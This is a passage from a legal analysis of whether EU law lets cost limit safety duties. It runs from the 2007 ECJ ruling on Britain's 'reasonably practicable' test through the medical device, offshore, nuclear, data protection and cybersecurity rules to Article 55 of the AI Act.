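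Technical feasibility is also hard to apply. Stopping work altogether is always technically feasible, so the test has to assume that the activity continues, and the result then depends heavily on how one describes the activity. Vogel recounts a case from Howletts, a zoo near Canterbury that encouraged close contact between keepers and animals. After a tiger killed a keeper there in 1994, a local safety officer banned direct contact with the adult tigers. A tribunal cancelled the ban, and the High Court upheld that decision in 1996, holding that the law did not allow officers to ban a danger that was essential to the nature of the business. The judge found support in Article 6 of the Directive, which mentions "the nature of the activities of the enterprise". Keeping people and tigers apart is technically easy, so Mengozzi's test would require it if the activity is running a zoo, but the answer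 is much less obvious if the activity is running a zoo where keepers mix with tigers.

The Court neither adopted nor rejected Mengozzi's view of cost. It cited his Opinion once, on the meaning of Article 5(4), and mentioned cost only when it summarised the two sides' arguments. Mengozzi had told the judges that they could dismiss the case without deciding that point, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought about it.

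### How people read the result

The British authorities treated the judgment as a vindication. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, told Scottish lawyers that the government's press release was headlined "European Court supports UK safety laws". He found the celebration odd, because the defence hardly ever succeeds in prosecutions under section 2. People inside HSE told him they had been more worried about the many everyday decisions by inspectors that never reach a court.

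The Times's law report went a little further than the judges had, stating that the British wording "did not entail an infringement of European Community law". An extract appears in *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (sally, 2007), posted on a legal library's website. The Court's own press release, *La Cour rejette le recours de la Commission* (European Court of Justice, 2007), said only that the Commission had not proved its case.

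The trade unions deplored the judgment but read it almost as broadly as the government did. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) reported that the Court had accepted financial limits on the duty to ensure safety. Walter Cerfeda of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) feared that the ruling would encourage governments that wanted to weaken workers' rights. His fear may have been reasonable as a political forecast, but the Court had held only that the Commission failed to prove financial limits unlawful, and had not accepted them.

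Their deeper objection was moral. Vogel's introduction to a special report in the HESA Newsletter (2007) describes a manager who leaves a slightly faulty machine alone because repairing it would cost far more than the occasional spoiled part. Applying the same reasoning to a health risk, he argued, puts a price on a worker's life. HSE usually replies that its figures are values for small reductions in risk, not for particular people. That reply does not answer Vogel's further argument that a cost test tends to leave the most risk with the people who have the least power to refuse it, because protecting a building labourer costs more than protecting a senior executive. He thought that everyone has the same right to safety and that a business unable to afford it should not be operating.

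The British test partly offsets this, because a labourer's greater risk also justifies greater spending. But if two workers face the same risk and one is much more expensive to protect, the employer may lawfully leave that one in more danger.

Some evidence suggests that the phrase affected enforcement. Vogel cites a 1992 comparison of how inspectors in six countries dealt with styrene, a hazardous chemical. British inspectors could call for spending of only 10 to 20% of what Italian or Scandinavian companies spent. The study attributes this partly to the difficulty of arguing about reasonable practicability in court, and partly to a shortage of specialist inspectors and the lack of a national assessment of the chemical's dangers. It therefore cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

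British unions disagreed about whether the wording was the problem. The Scottish Trades Union Congress sent the Commission examples of the phrase hindering the Directive, and the public-service union UNISON wanted to abolish the defence. The national Trades Union Congress thought the real problem was weak enforcement. An official of Prospect, the inspectors' union, told Vogel that the wording had never limited its members' ability to act. He blamed a shortage of inspectors and low fines, with a median of around £7,000. If he was right, hiring more inspectors would have made more difference than a stricter legal test.

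Lawyers were the most cautious in reading the judgment. McDonald thought the Commission could bring another case using Mengozzi's argument and would normally expect to win. He suggested that injured workers could meanwhile cite Mengozzi's Opinion in British courts, which had to interpret national law in line with the directives behind it. Stewart considered the matter closed for the time being for prosecutions under the 1974 Act, but still open for the many British regulations that implemented later directives.

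Bonardi (2008), in *La Corte di giustizia e l'obbligo di sicurezza del datore di lavoro*, stressed that the Court never declared the British limit compatible with the Directive. The outcome surprised Bonardi, a labour lawyer at the University of Milan, because the Court had usually required national law to implement directives clearly and precisely, and the British phrase might have failed for ambiguity alone. She attributed the result to judicial restraint, suggesting that the judges may have been reluctant to interfere with a common-law system, or with a Eurosceptic country at a delicate moment, as Gordon Brown was replacing Tony Blair. She offered the political explanation as conjecture and found neither reason sufficient.

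Bonardi's reading fits the text of the judgment best. McDonald's prediction was plausible but gave the Opinion more weight than a court's silence can justify.

### What happened to the phrase afterwards

The Commission did not bring the second case McDonald had imagined, and it can no longer do so because Britain has left the EU. Britain's departure also weakened the argument he recommended to injured workers, which depended on the duty to interpret British law in line with EU directives.

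British courts had disagreed about that argument before 2007. In *Hawkes*, a 1998 case about lifting heavy loads, the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had meant "reasonably practicable" in its traditional sense, even in regulations that implemented a directive. In 2004 a Scottish court took the opposite view in *Skinner v Scottish Ambulance Service*. According to Vogel, the judgment was one of the few to mention an actual sum of money, and the court concluded from the directives that a cost-benefit calculation was not relevant.

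Ireland had sided with Britain over the draft Directive and at first resisted changing its law. Its Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005 then kept the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefined it to match the force majeure exception, apparently with the Commission's approval, as Stewart describes. Under section 2(6), the employer must first have exercised all due care and put the necessary protective measures in place. It may then refuse a further measure as grossly disproportionate, but only in view of the unusual, unforeseeable and exceptional nature of whatever might cause the accident. An Irish factory would struggle to use that definition to refuse a guard against an ordinary, predictable injury. The phrase therefore remains in use inside the EU after Brexit, but with a narrower meaning than in Britain.

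Malta and Cyprus, which also have historic links with British law, had not settled their approach when Agence Europe reported on the Opinion in February 2007.

Italy's experience shows how much the meaning of "reasonably practicable" can change. A 1980 directive on chemical, physical and biological hazards used the phrase, and the 1991 Italian law implementing the directive used words that mean "concretely achievable". Bonardi explains that Italian courts, relying on the constitution's protection of health, took this to require the greatest safety that technology allows. In 1996 Italy's Constitutional Court limited criminal punishment to employers who fail to use measures generally practised in their industry. Critics feared that a whole industry could then keep a new safeguard from becoming compulsory by agreeing not to adopt it. Bonardi thought the fear exaggerated, because the ruling concerned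 only criminal law and the relevant standard was the highest in Europe.

### What the case is authority for

Case C-127/05 is authority that Article 5(1) and (4) of the Framework Directive do not oblige member states to impose no-fault liability on employers. It also confirms, following earlier cases, that the Commission must prove an infringement without relying on presumptions. On the UK wording, the Court found only that the Commission's arguments did not prove a breach of the Directive. It did not hold that the gross disproportion test complies with the Directive, still less that EU law in general allows a safety measure to be omitted because it is expensive.

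The judgment concerned how one member state had transposed a directive on workers' safety, so it does not bind anyone interpreting Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies directly and protects a much wider public. An AI provider also cannot rely on much of Britain's defence, because it came from features specific to the Directive, such as the freedom that Article 5(4) gives to national governments, the treaty's reference to minimum requirements, and the Council's concern about how common-law judges read statutes.

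A provider that wants cost to count would get little from the judgment beyond the point that a duty in absolute terms need not mean zero risk, which the Commission had already conceded. An official who wants to exclude cost would find more help in Mengozzi's Opinion. But Mengozzi relied on the priority he thought the Directive gave to the individual worker over the enterprise, and the official would have to find a similar priority in the AI Act. The official would also need to avoid the Commission's 2007 mistake by saying how much safety the duty requires before arguing that a company has provided too little.

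## Does EU law elsewhere let cost limit a safety duty?

EU law lets cost limit safety duties in several fields, but to very different extents. The law on cancer-causing chemicals gives employers no room to consider cost. Data protection and cybersecurity laws require companies to take cost into account, without giving safety extra weight. Between these extremes, a 2013 directive on oil and gas rigs uses the British test of gross disproportion almost word for word, and a 2014 directive on nuclear plants calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements.

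Many people nevertheless believe that EU safety law does not allow cost to be balanced against risk. Their best evidence is a dispute over medical devices, in which the European Commission objected to ALARP itself.

### Carcinogens at work

*Directive 2004/37/EC* (2004), one of the individual directives that add detail to the EU's Framework Directive, protects workers from substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. An employer must replace such a substance with a safer one if this is technically possible. If it is not, the employer must use the substance in a closed system, again if technically possible. If neither is possible, the employer must reduce exposure to carcinogens to "as low a level as is technically possible".

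The employer can skip any of these steps only if it is technically impossible, so the directive's test is close to the one that Mengozzi read into the Framework Directive. Suppose twenty workers at a plating works breathe a carcinogen, and a sealed process would cost £2 million and prevent one fatal cancer in a thousand years of operation. At HSE's 2003 value for a death, doubled for cancer, the benefit over 25 years is about £67,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the general British test would let the company refuse a measure costing more than about £670,000, unless good practice already called for it. The directive would require the sealed process if it is technically possible.

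Cost does enter earlier, when lawmakers set limits on the concentration of each substance in the air. In December 2025 the Council of the EU, working on the directive's sixth revision, wanted these limits to be based on "a thorough assessment of the socio-economic impact and feasibility factors". When the institutions reached a political agreement in June 2026, the European Commission estimated that the revision could prevent around 1,700 cases of lung cancer over 40 years and save up to €1.16 billion in healthcare costs.

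The timetables also give industry time to adapt. The limit for benzene fell from 1 part per million to 0.5 in April 2024 and to 0.2 in April 2026. Employers in underground mining and tunnel construction got three years longer than others to meet the limit for diesel exhaust.

An employer who meets the limit still has a separate duty to reduce exposure as far as technology allows. If the concentration in a workshop is half the permitted level, the employer must still lower it if that is technically possible. Lawmakers may consider cost when they set the limit, but an employer may not use cost as a reason to stop reducing exposure below it.

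### Medical devices and ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. CEN, a European standards body, publishes it as EN ISO 14971, and manufacturers used it to gain a presumption of conformity with the EU's medical devices directives. Those directives required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2007 edition let manufacturers decide how much risk was acceptable, and one of its annexes included ALARP.

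A regular review confirmed ISO 14971 by a broad majority in October 2010, and the Commission formally objected the next month. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* reported that the objection covered 11 standards, and that the Commission wanted them changed or no longer cited in companies' technical files. The international committee in charge of ISO 14971 defended it and asked the Commission to use "less damaging tools" in future, according to RAJ Devices' *Key standards committee takes on European Commission objections to EN/ISO 14971*.

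The result was CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), which kept the body of the standard unchanged and added new annexes on where it departed from EU law. The annexes list seven "content deviations", and four of them concern when a manufacturer may stop:

- A manufacturer may not disregard negligible risks.
- It may not apply its own threshold of acceptable risk before it has reduced every risk as far as possible and weighed all the risks against the device's benefit.
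- It may not use ALARP "with regard to economic considerations", because the directives require risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations".
- It may not stop once a control has brought a risk down to an "acceptable level", unless further controls would not improve safety.

Under these points, a manufacturer could clearly stop work on safety only if nothing more would make the device safer. But the maker of an insulin pump, for example, can nearly always add another sensor or run another trial.

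The organisations that had to apply this rule said it was unworkable. Notified bodies are the certifiers that check many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them in the EU. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), which certifiers wrote with industry associations, warned that a strict reading did not establish "where to stop" and might deprive patients of safe devices they could afford.

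The group's best legal argument came from the 1993 preamble to the main medical devices directive, under which any reference to "reducing" risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". This recital dealt with the disputed wording itself, and it is much more favourable to industry than the one in the Framework Directive, which warns against subordinating safety to purely economic considerations.

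BONEZONE's *How Far is "Possible" for Risk Management?*, an article in a trade publication, adds that the binding requirements do not mention economic considerations and so do not forbid them. That is true but proves little, since the requirements do not permit them either. The article also concedes that the directive on active implants, such as pacemakers, has no recital on economic considerations. The Commission's reading was therefore doubtful for most devices but easier to defend for active implants. Manufacturers received that reading through an "informative" annex to a standard, which has much less authority than a court judgment.

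The notified bodies proposed their own rules for when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. It could stop when it had met a harmonised standard for its kind of device or, if there was none, another recognised standard. Without either, it had to find the best means of reducing the risk and justify its criteria from past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. The notified bodies accepted that economic considerations "will always be relevant" to decisions, but insisted that a manufacturer must not trade safety for business advantage. According to the paper's cover, the Commission had not accepted it.

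*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes consultants who told manufacturers to keep any analysis of the economic impact of risk in a separate document. A company that followed this advice would still weigh cost, but the certifier would not see how, whereas under the British test it would at least have to defend its figures.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also found that certifiers now accept state-of-the-art controls as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. They think "state of the art" in this field means something closer to current good practice in industry. If so, cost is probably a factor again, without anyone having discussed it, because the controls an industry generally uses are the ones its members were willing to pay for. HSE also relies on good practice, but it is supposed to weigh the costs and benefits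 before recognising a practice.

In 2017, the EU replaced the old rules with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Devices Regulation. It kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it as reducing risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". CEN/CENELEC withdrew the 2012 edition of the standard in December 2019.

This definition limits how far manufacturers must reduce risk, but the limit is not based on cost. The comparison is between risks and benefits to the patient, which the regulation describes as arising from the device's performance in normal use. Suppose a thicker casing would make a pacemaker less likely to leak, but the larger implant would cause more complications in surgery. The manufacturer may reject the thicker casing if patients would be worse off overall. If a different alloy would prevent the leak with no medical drawback but cost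 four times as much, the definition does not excuse the manufacturer from using it.

A manufacturer could reply that a device too expensive for hospitals to buy benefits nobody, which was the notified bodies' point about affordability. This argument has some force when the extra cost would take a useful device off the market, but none when the cost would only reduce the manufacturer's profit.

### Oil rigs and nuclear plants

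The EU adopted the Offshore Safety Directive (2013/30/EU) in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The Directive requires offshore oil and gas operators to ensure that the remaining risks of a major accident are "acceptable". It defines a risk as acceptable when the "time, cost or effort" of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the safety gained.

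In *Edwards*, Asquith spoke of "money, time or trouble" and "a gross disproportion". The directive plainly adopts this British idea, because its wording is so similar. EU legislation has therefore used gross disproportion as the test of a safety duty for accidents that can kill many people and pollute a sea.

The directive also requires operators to take all "suitable" measures to prevent major accidents, and defines "suitable" to include "consideration of proportionate effort and cost". Under Article 3, operators must also reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the risk is not acceptable while a measure could reduce it further at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate. The definition of "suitable", read alone, might let an operator refuse a blowout detector costing three times its expected benefit, but the stricter Article 3 test would probably decide the matter.

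The directive is more lenient than HSE's approach in that its definition of acceptable risk has no upper limit, whereas HSE treats some risks as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. A very dangerous rig could satisfy the definition if every improvement were ruinously expensive. However, the definition also requires regard to "best practice risk levels compatible with the undertaking", which should stop an operator from calling a risk acceptable when similar rigs operate at a fraction of that risk.

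Under Article 6 of the 2014 nuclear safety directive, nuclear licence holders must assess, verify and continuously improve safety "as far as reasonably practicable", a phrase borrowed from Britain. The Council adopted the directive under the Euratom Treaty, a separate treaty that the EU institutions also administer.

Article 8a sets the objective of preventing accidents and, if one occurs, avoiding large or early releases of radioactive material. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, this objective comes from those that western European nuclear regulators had written for new reactors. It applies in full to any plant that receives its first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it is a reference for the "timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements".

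The difference resembles the allowance HSE makes for old plant, since rebuilding the containment of a forty-year-old reactor may be prohibitively expensive. Neither article mentions gross disproportion, though, so a national regulator need not give "reasonably practicable" exactly the weighting it has in Britain.

The EU adopted both directives while Britain was still a member state, six and seven years after the 2007 judgment. They make it hard to argue that weighing cost against safety is foreign to EU law, though they do not show that the British phrase complied with the Framework Directive.

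### Emissions, personal data and networks

Directive 2010/75/EU on industrial emissions requires factories, power stations and other large installations to operate under permits based on "best available techniques". "Best" means the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, but "available" limits the choice to techniques that an industry can use "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages".

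Cost matters mainly at the level of the industry. The Commission brings together governments, companies and environmental groups to compare techniques for, say, glassmaking, and adopts conclusions that include the range of emissions those techniques achieve. National authorities set each permit's limits so that emissions stay within the range. If a technique is viable for glassmakers in general, a glassmaker that is short of money cannot argue that the technique is unavailable for that reason.

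A particular site can get a looser limit if meeting the range would lead to "disproportionately higher costs compared to the environmental benefits" because of the site's location, local environmental conditions or the technical characteristics of the installation. The directive does not include the word "grossly", so the operator has less to show than under the British test, but only those reasons count.

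The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more readily allows organisations to consider cost. Article 32 requires those that handle personal data to "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, "the costs of implementation", the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article does not rank these factors. A company deciding whether to encrypt an old archive may weigh the cost against the risk to the people whose data it contains, and does not have to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to that risk.

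Cost still does not justify poor security. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has interpreted the same reference to cost in Article 25 to mean that a company may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but may not choose an ineffective one to save money.

In 2023 the Court of Justice considered Article 32 in a case where hackers had published Bulgarian tax agency data on more than six million people. It held that a leak does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, and that national courts must examine the measures in light of the risks and the factors listed in the article. As in *Edwards*, the outcome does not settle whether the organisation had done enough beforehand.

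NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers operators of essential and important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the state of the art, relevant standards and "the cost of implementation". The organisation's size also affects what counts as proportionate. HSE tells its inspectors to ignore size, so a small company can cite its size to argue for lesser measures under NIS2 but not under the British test.

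Both laws list cost alongside the state of the art, which suggests that the two are separate considerations. In the emissions directive, by contrast, cost is part of what makes a technique "available". A company has to read the legal definition of a phrase like "state of the art" or "best available" to know whether it includes affordability.

### Proportionality when the text is silent

Many safety duties, including the general duty in the Framework Directive, neither mention cost nor exclude it. Britain argued in 2007 that proportionality must partly determine what that general duty requires, but the Court did not address the argument.

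Proportionality limits what public authorities may impose. The Court of Justice gave a standard account of it in 1990 in *Fedesa*, a challenge to an EU ban on the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, it must be the least burdensome of the suitable measures available, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The Court upheld the ban and said it would strike down legislation in such a field only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

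Proportionality can affect a duty in two ways even when the text does not mention cost. First, if the wording has more than one possible meaning, judges can prefer the one that keeps the burden proportionate. They cannot use the principle to rewrite clear words, so an employer could not use it to add "unless too expensive" to the carcinogens directive. Second, when an authority applies the duty to a particular company, by ordering a measure or imposing a fine, its decision must be proportionate, and the company can challenge it in court on that ground.

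Suppose the Commission ordered an AI provider to run a second monitoring system over every conversation, at €40 million a year. If a €5 million filter would catch the same misuse, the order would be unnecessarily burdensome and the provider should win a challenge to it. If only the €40 million system would catch the misuse, the provider would have to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the danger. That argument might succeed if the misuse was minor, but it would be very hard to make if the misuse could help someone cause mass casualties.

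The Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, over fears that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, which made it, challenged the ban, arguing that the science was uncertain. In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. It described cost-benefit analysis as "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality" where authorities manage risk. It also held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations.

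Pfizer's case suggests that EU judges, like British ones, would weigh cost with a strong bias towards safety when lives are at stake. But proportionality is a looser test than gross disproportion, with no factor of 2 or 10 and no list of costs that a company may count. In *Fedesa* and *Pfizer*, the judges were also deciding whether to overturn a choice made by the EU institutions, to which they gave considerable latitude. A company that decides for itself to omit a measure cannot expect the same latitude.

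### What silence means for the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act also does not mention cost. An official could argue that the omission is deliberate, because Parliament and the Council had written cost into the GDPR in 2016 and NIS2 in 2022 and could easily have done so again in 2024. The comparison is closest for cybersecurity, where Article 55 requires "adequate" protection for these models but, unlike NIS2, does not refer to cost.

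A provider could use the carcinogens directive to argue the opposite, since the EU can write "technically possible" when it wants technology to be the only limit, and Article 55 does not use those words. The two arguments largely cancel out, because together they show that the legislature knew how to settle the question either way but did not do so in Article 55.

The drafting history of another part of the Act provides some evidence, though it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, rather than general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino noticed that the Commission had taken this phrase from the Medical Devices Regulation but left out its definition of the phrase, which refers to the benefit-risk ratio. They inferred that the Commission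 meant to make no allowance for what companies and the public would give up to reduce the risk.

They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and reduced "as far as technically feasible", with measures weighed against the benefits of the system. Their argument for letting companies weigh costs openly is persuasive after what happened with medical devices. But "technically feasible" is poor wording for that purpose, since on its face the phrase excludes cost, just as the carcinogens directive does. The final Act kept those words for high-risk systems but did not include them in Article 55.

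The Offshore Safety Directive defines "acceptable" risk as risk that would be grossly disproportionate to reduce further, but this definition does not apply across EU law. In the Medical Devices Regulation, an acceptable risk is one that the benefit to patients outweighs. A provider that wants to use the offshore meaning for an AI model would therefore have to find support for it in the Act or the Code.

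Article 55 does not mention cost, and is probably best read as leaving it to the principle of proportionality. On that reading, a provider could choose the cheapest of several equally effective measures and resist an order whose cost is far out of proportion to the risk. It could not refuse a measure merely because it is expensive or because a competitor does without it. For serious risks, the result would often be close to that of the British test, but providers would have much less guidance on where the limit lies.

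Until the Court of Justice interprets Article 55, providers will have to deal with the Commission's interpretation, and the Commission's record is mixed. In the medical devices dispute, it took the view that manufacturers could not take cost into account or set their own threshold of acceptable risk in advance. But the Code it published in 2025 lets AI providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk if they justify them.

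## What does the AI Act itself require of the most capable models?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The phrase "state of the art" appears only in the duty to evaluate. The Article sets no explicit limit of cost, feasibility or reasonableness on the duty to mitigate, but it also does not specify how far the provider must reduce a risk.

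These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 55. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps the article's original wording.

### The four duties

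A provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" modifies "protocols and tools", so it sets a standard for how well the provider looks for risks, not for how it deals with those it finds.

Suppose a provider uses a set of questions from 2024 to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nearly every new model answers them correctly. The test no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. If evaluators elsewhere have better tests, the provider probably breaches the Article by keeping the old one because it is cheap. However, the Article also calls for "standardised" methods, and a method usually becomes standard only after many people have used it,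 by which time researchers may be using newer ones. The Article does not specify whether using a standardised method or a state-of-the-art one takes priority.

The Act does not always require outside testers. Under *Recital 114*, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, especially before first releasing a model, but the testing can be internal or independent, "as appropriate". The recital does not clearly settle whether a provider should delay a launch by two months for outside testing.

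The duty to mitigate matters most for expensive safeguards. As the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. Because the risks need only be "possible", the provider cannot wait for proof that harm is likely. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but the Article does not state how far the provider must reduce it. An official could argue that the provider must continue until nothing more would help, while a provider could argue that any reduction is enough, which would make the duty nearly worthless.

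The Act is also unclear about how the duty applies to a model still in training. Article 55 covers risks from development, but Article 2(8), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 114 favours applying the duty during training, since it refers to measures "along the entire model's lifecycle".

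The provider must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Recital 115 refers to incidents that occur "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The legislature therefore accepted that a provider may try to prevent harm and fail, so an incident should not by itself prove a breach, just as a roof fall did not in *Edwards*.

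Finally, the provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the provider's safeguards, so the adequate level presumably depends on how much harm a thief could do with the model.

### What "state of the art" applies to

The Act uses the phrase in several other places, and attaches it to different things.

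| Provision | What the state of the art applies to |
|---|---|
| Article 4a | Security for sensitive personal data used to detect and correct bias |
| Article 8 | How high-risk AI systems meet their requirements ("generally acknowledged" state of the art) |
| Article 25 | Information and technical help that a supplier gives the maker of a high-risk system ("generally acknowledged" again) |
| Article 51 | The thresholds for classifying a model as a systemic-risk model |
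| Article 53 | Technology for detecting that a copyright holder has opted out |
| Article 55 | Protocols and tools for evaluating systemic-risk models |

The European Commission has added another use in its published answers about the Act, where "state-of-the-art" describes the most advanced models themselves.

Article 4a requires state-of-the-art protection for personal data, but the legislature chose "adequate" for the security of a systemic-risk model. A provider could reasonably infer from this difference that its security may fall somewhat short of the best available.

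The Omnibus provides one recent argument against that inference, though a weak one. It added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system is exempt if it was not intended to generate such material and has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An official could read "adequate" in Article 55 the same way, but the preamble explains a new prohibition and was written two years after the legislature chose the word for Article 55.

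### What fills the gap in the duty to mitigate

Since Article 55 does not say how much mitigation is enough, a provider has to look for limits elsewhere in the Act. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) limits which risks count. A risk must

- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones;
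- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the companies that build on and distribute the model.

A chatbot that gives one taxpayer bad advice does not create a systemic risk, but a model that could help many people attack hospital computers probably does. Article 55 does not require a provider to install a second monitoring system over every conversation if it would mainly catch rude answers. But the provider cannot rely on the definition of systemic risk to leave out a system that would catch attempts to make weapons. The words "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition describe the harm and do not limit the provider's duty to reasonable measures.

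A provider could also argue that a risk is not "specific" to the most advanced capabilities if older models that anyone can download already give an attacker the same help. The argument is fair if the new model adds nothing, but poor if the new model makes the attack easier or more reliable.

Article 3(2) defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. HSE starts from much the same idea, but also publishes money values for injuries and rough limits on the yearly risk of death. The EU has nothing comparable for AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines. It warns that if companies may choose their own method, some will choose one that makes their risks look small, which it calls "risk hacking".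 The paper is about how companies classify AI systems, but a provider deciding whether it has mitigated its risks enough has the same incentive.

Recital 114 lists ways for a provider to keep assessing and mitigating risk, including governance processes, monitoring after release and "appropriate measures" throughout the model's life. An appropriate measure is presumably one that suits the risk, so a provider need not take every measure it can think of. The recital does not mention cost, and even if it did, it could not override the Article.

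Article 56(2)(d), which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, comes closer to a limit. It instructs the AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, on what codes of practice should cover. The codes' measures for assessing and managing systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account.

This is the Act's nearest equivalent to weighing a precaution against a danger. Unlike the British test, it is addressed to the people overseeing a code, so it does not directly excuse a provider from anything, and it has no counterpart to gross disproportion. It can still help a provider indirectly, because a company outside the Code can argue that the AI Office should not demand more from it under Article 55 than a proportionate code could demand from a signatory.

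Providers could also base an argument on the 2026 ban on sexual images. The Omnibus's preamble cites the "reasonable and adequate" wording as one reason why the ban is a proportionate interference with the freedom to conduct a business. A provider could say that the duty to mitigate needs the same qualification to be proportionate. An official could answer that the legislature could have amended any part of the Act in 2026 but did not add "reasonable" to Article 55.

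Neither argument is strong. The Omnibus made targeted changes, so it may have left Article 55 unchanged only because nobody proposed changing it. The preamble explains "reasonable" in terms of the particular system and how the provider releases it, for example as open source, and does not mention cost.

### The rules for high-risk systems

The Act goes into much more detail about high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 8, these systems must meet the requirements set for them, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase seems to mean what experts broadly accept, which may be some way behind the latest research.

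The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. Where appropriate, the provider must add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also inform the businesses that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Article does not specify who makes that judgement.

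These two requirements, neither of which appears in Article 55, apply together. A provider must reduce even an acceptable risk further if it can feasibly do so through the system's design, and it may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable, however hard it has tried to reduce it.

Cost might still matter under Article 9(3), which limits Article 9 to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, and retraining it on better data would cost €3 million. The provider might argue that it cannot reasonably mitigate this risk and that Article 9 therefore does not cover the risk.

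I doubt that this works. Article 9(3) also counts providing technical information as mitigation, and a warning to employers costs almost nothing. The risk would then still fall under Article 9, and the provider would have to reduce it as far as technically feasible. A more natural reading is that Article 9(3) excludes risks outside the provider's control, such as an employer who ignores every instruction. Some scholars nevertheless read Article 9 as close to ALARP.

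None of this applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. It also lets the Commission limit Article 9 for some of those products where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of the laws concerned, so the maker of an AI diagnostic device could face that regulation's benefit-risk test instead of the technical feasibility test in Article 9. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which systems and requirements this covers.

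### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal combined a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" with a requirement that any residual risk be judged acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this contradicted the Commission's own promise of a proportionate law "limited to the minimum necessary requirements". They also thought a duty with no clear end would encourage companies to stop reducing risks at an arbitrary point.

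The Council's 2022 version and the Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 both used reasonableness to limit the duty. The Parliament's version would also have made companies more open about how they judged a risk acceptable.

The final text keeps the Parliament's "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable". Only paragraph 3 of the final Article 9 uses "reasonably" to qualify the mitigation of risks. The Commission had put the reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art in Article 9, but it is now in Article 8.

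This was a limited concession to industry. Technical feasibility gives a provider a clearer limit on what it must do, because it can point to what current methods achieve, but the change does little for a provider that objects only to the cost.

### Why Article 9 does not cover models

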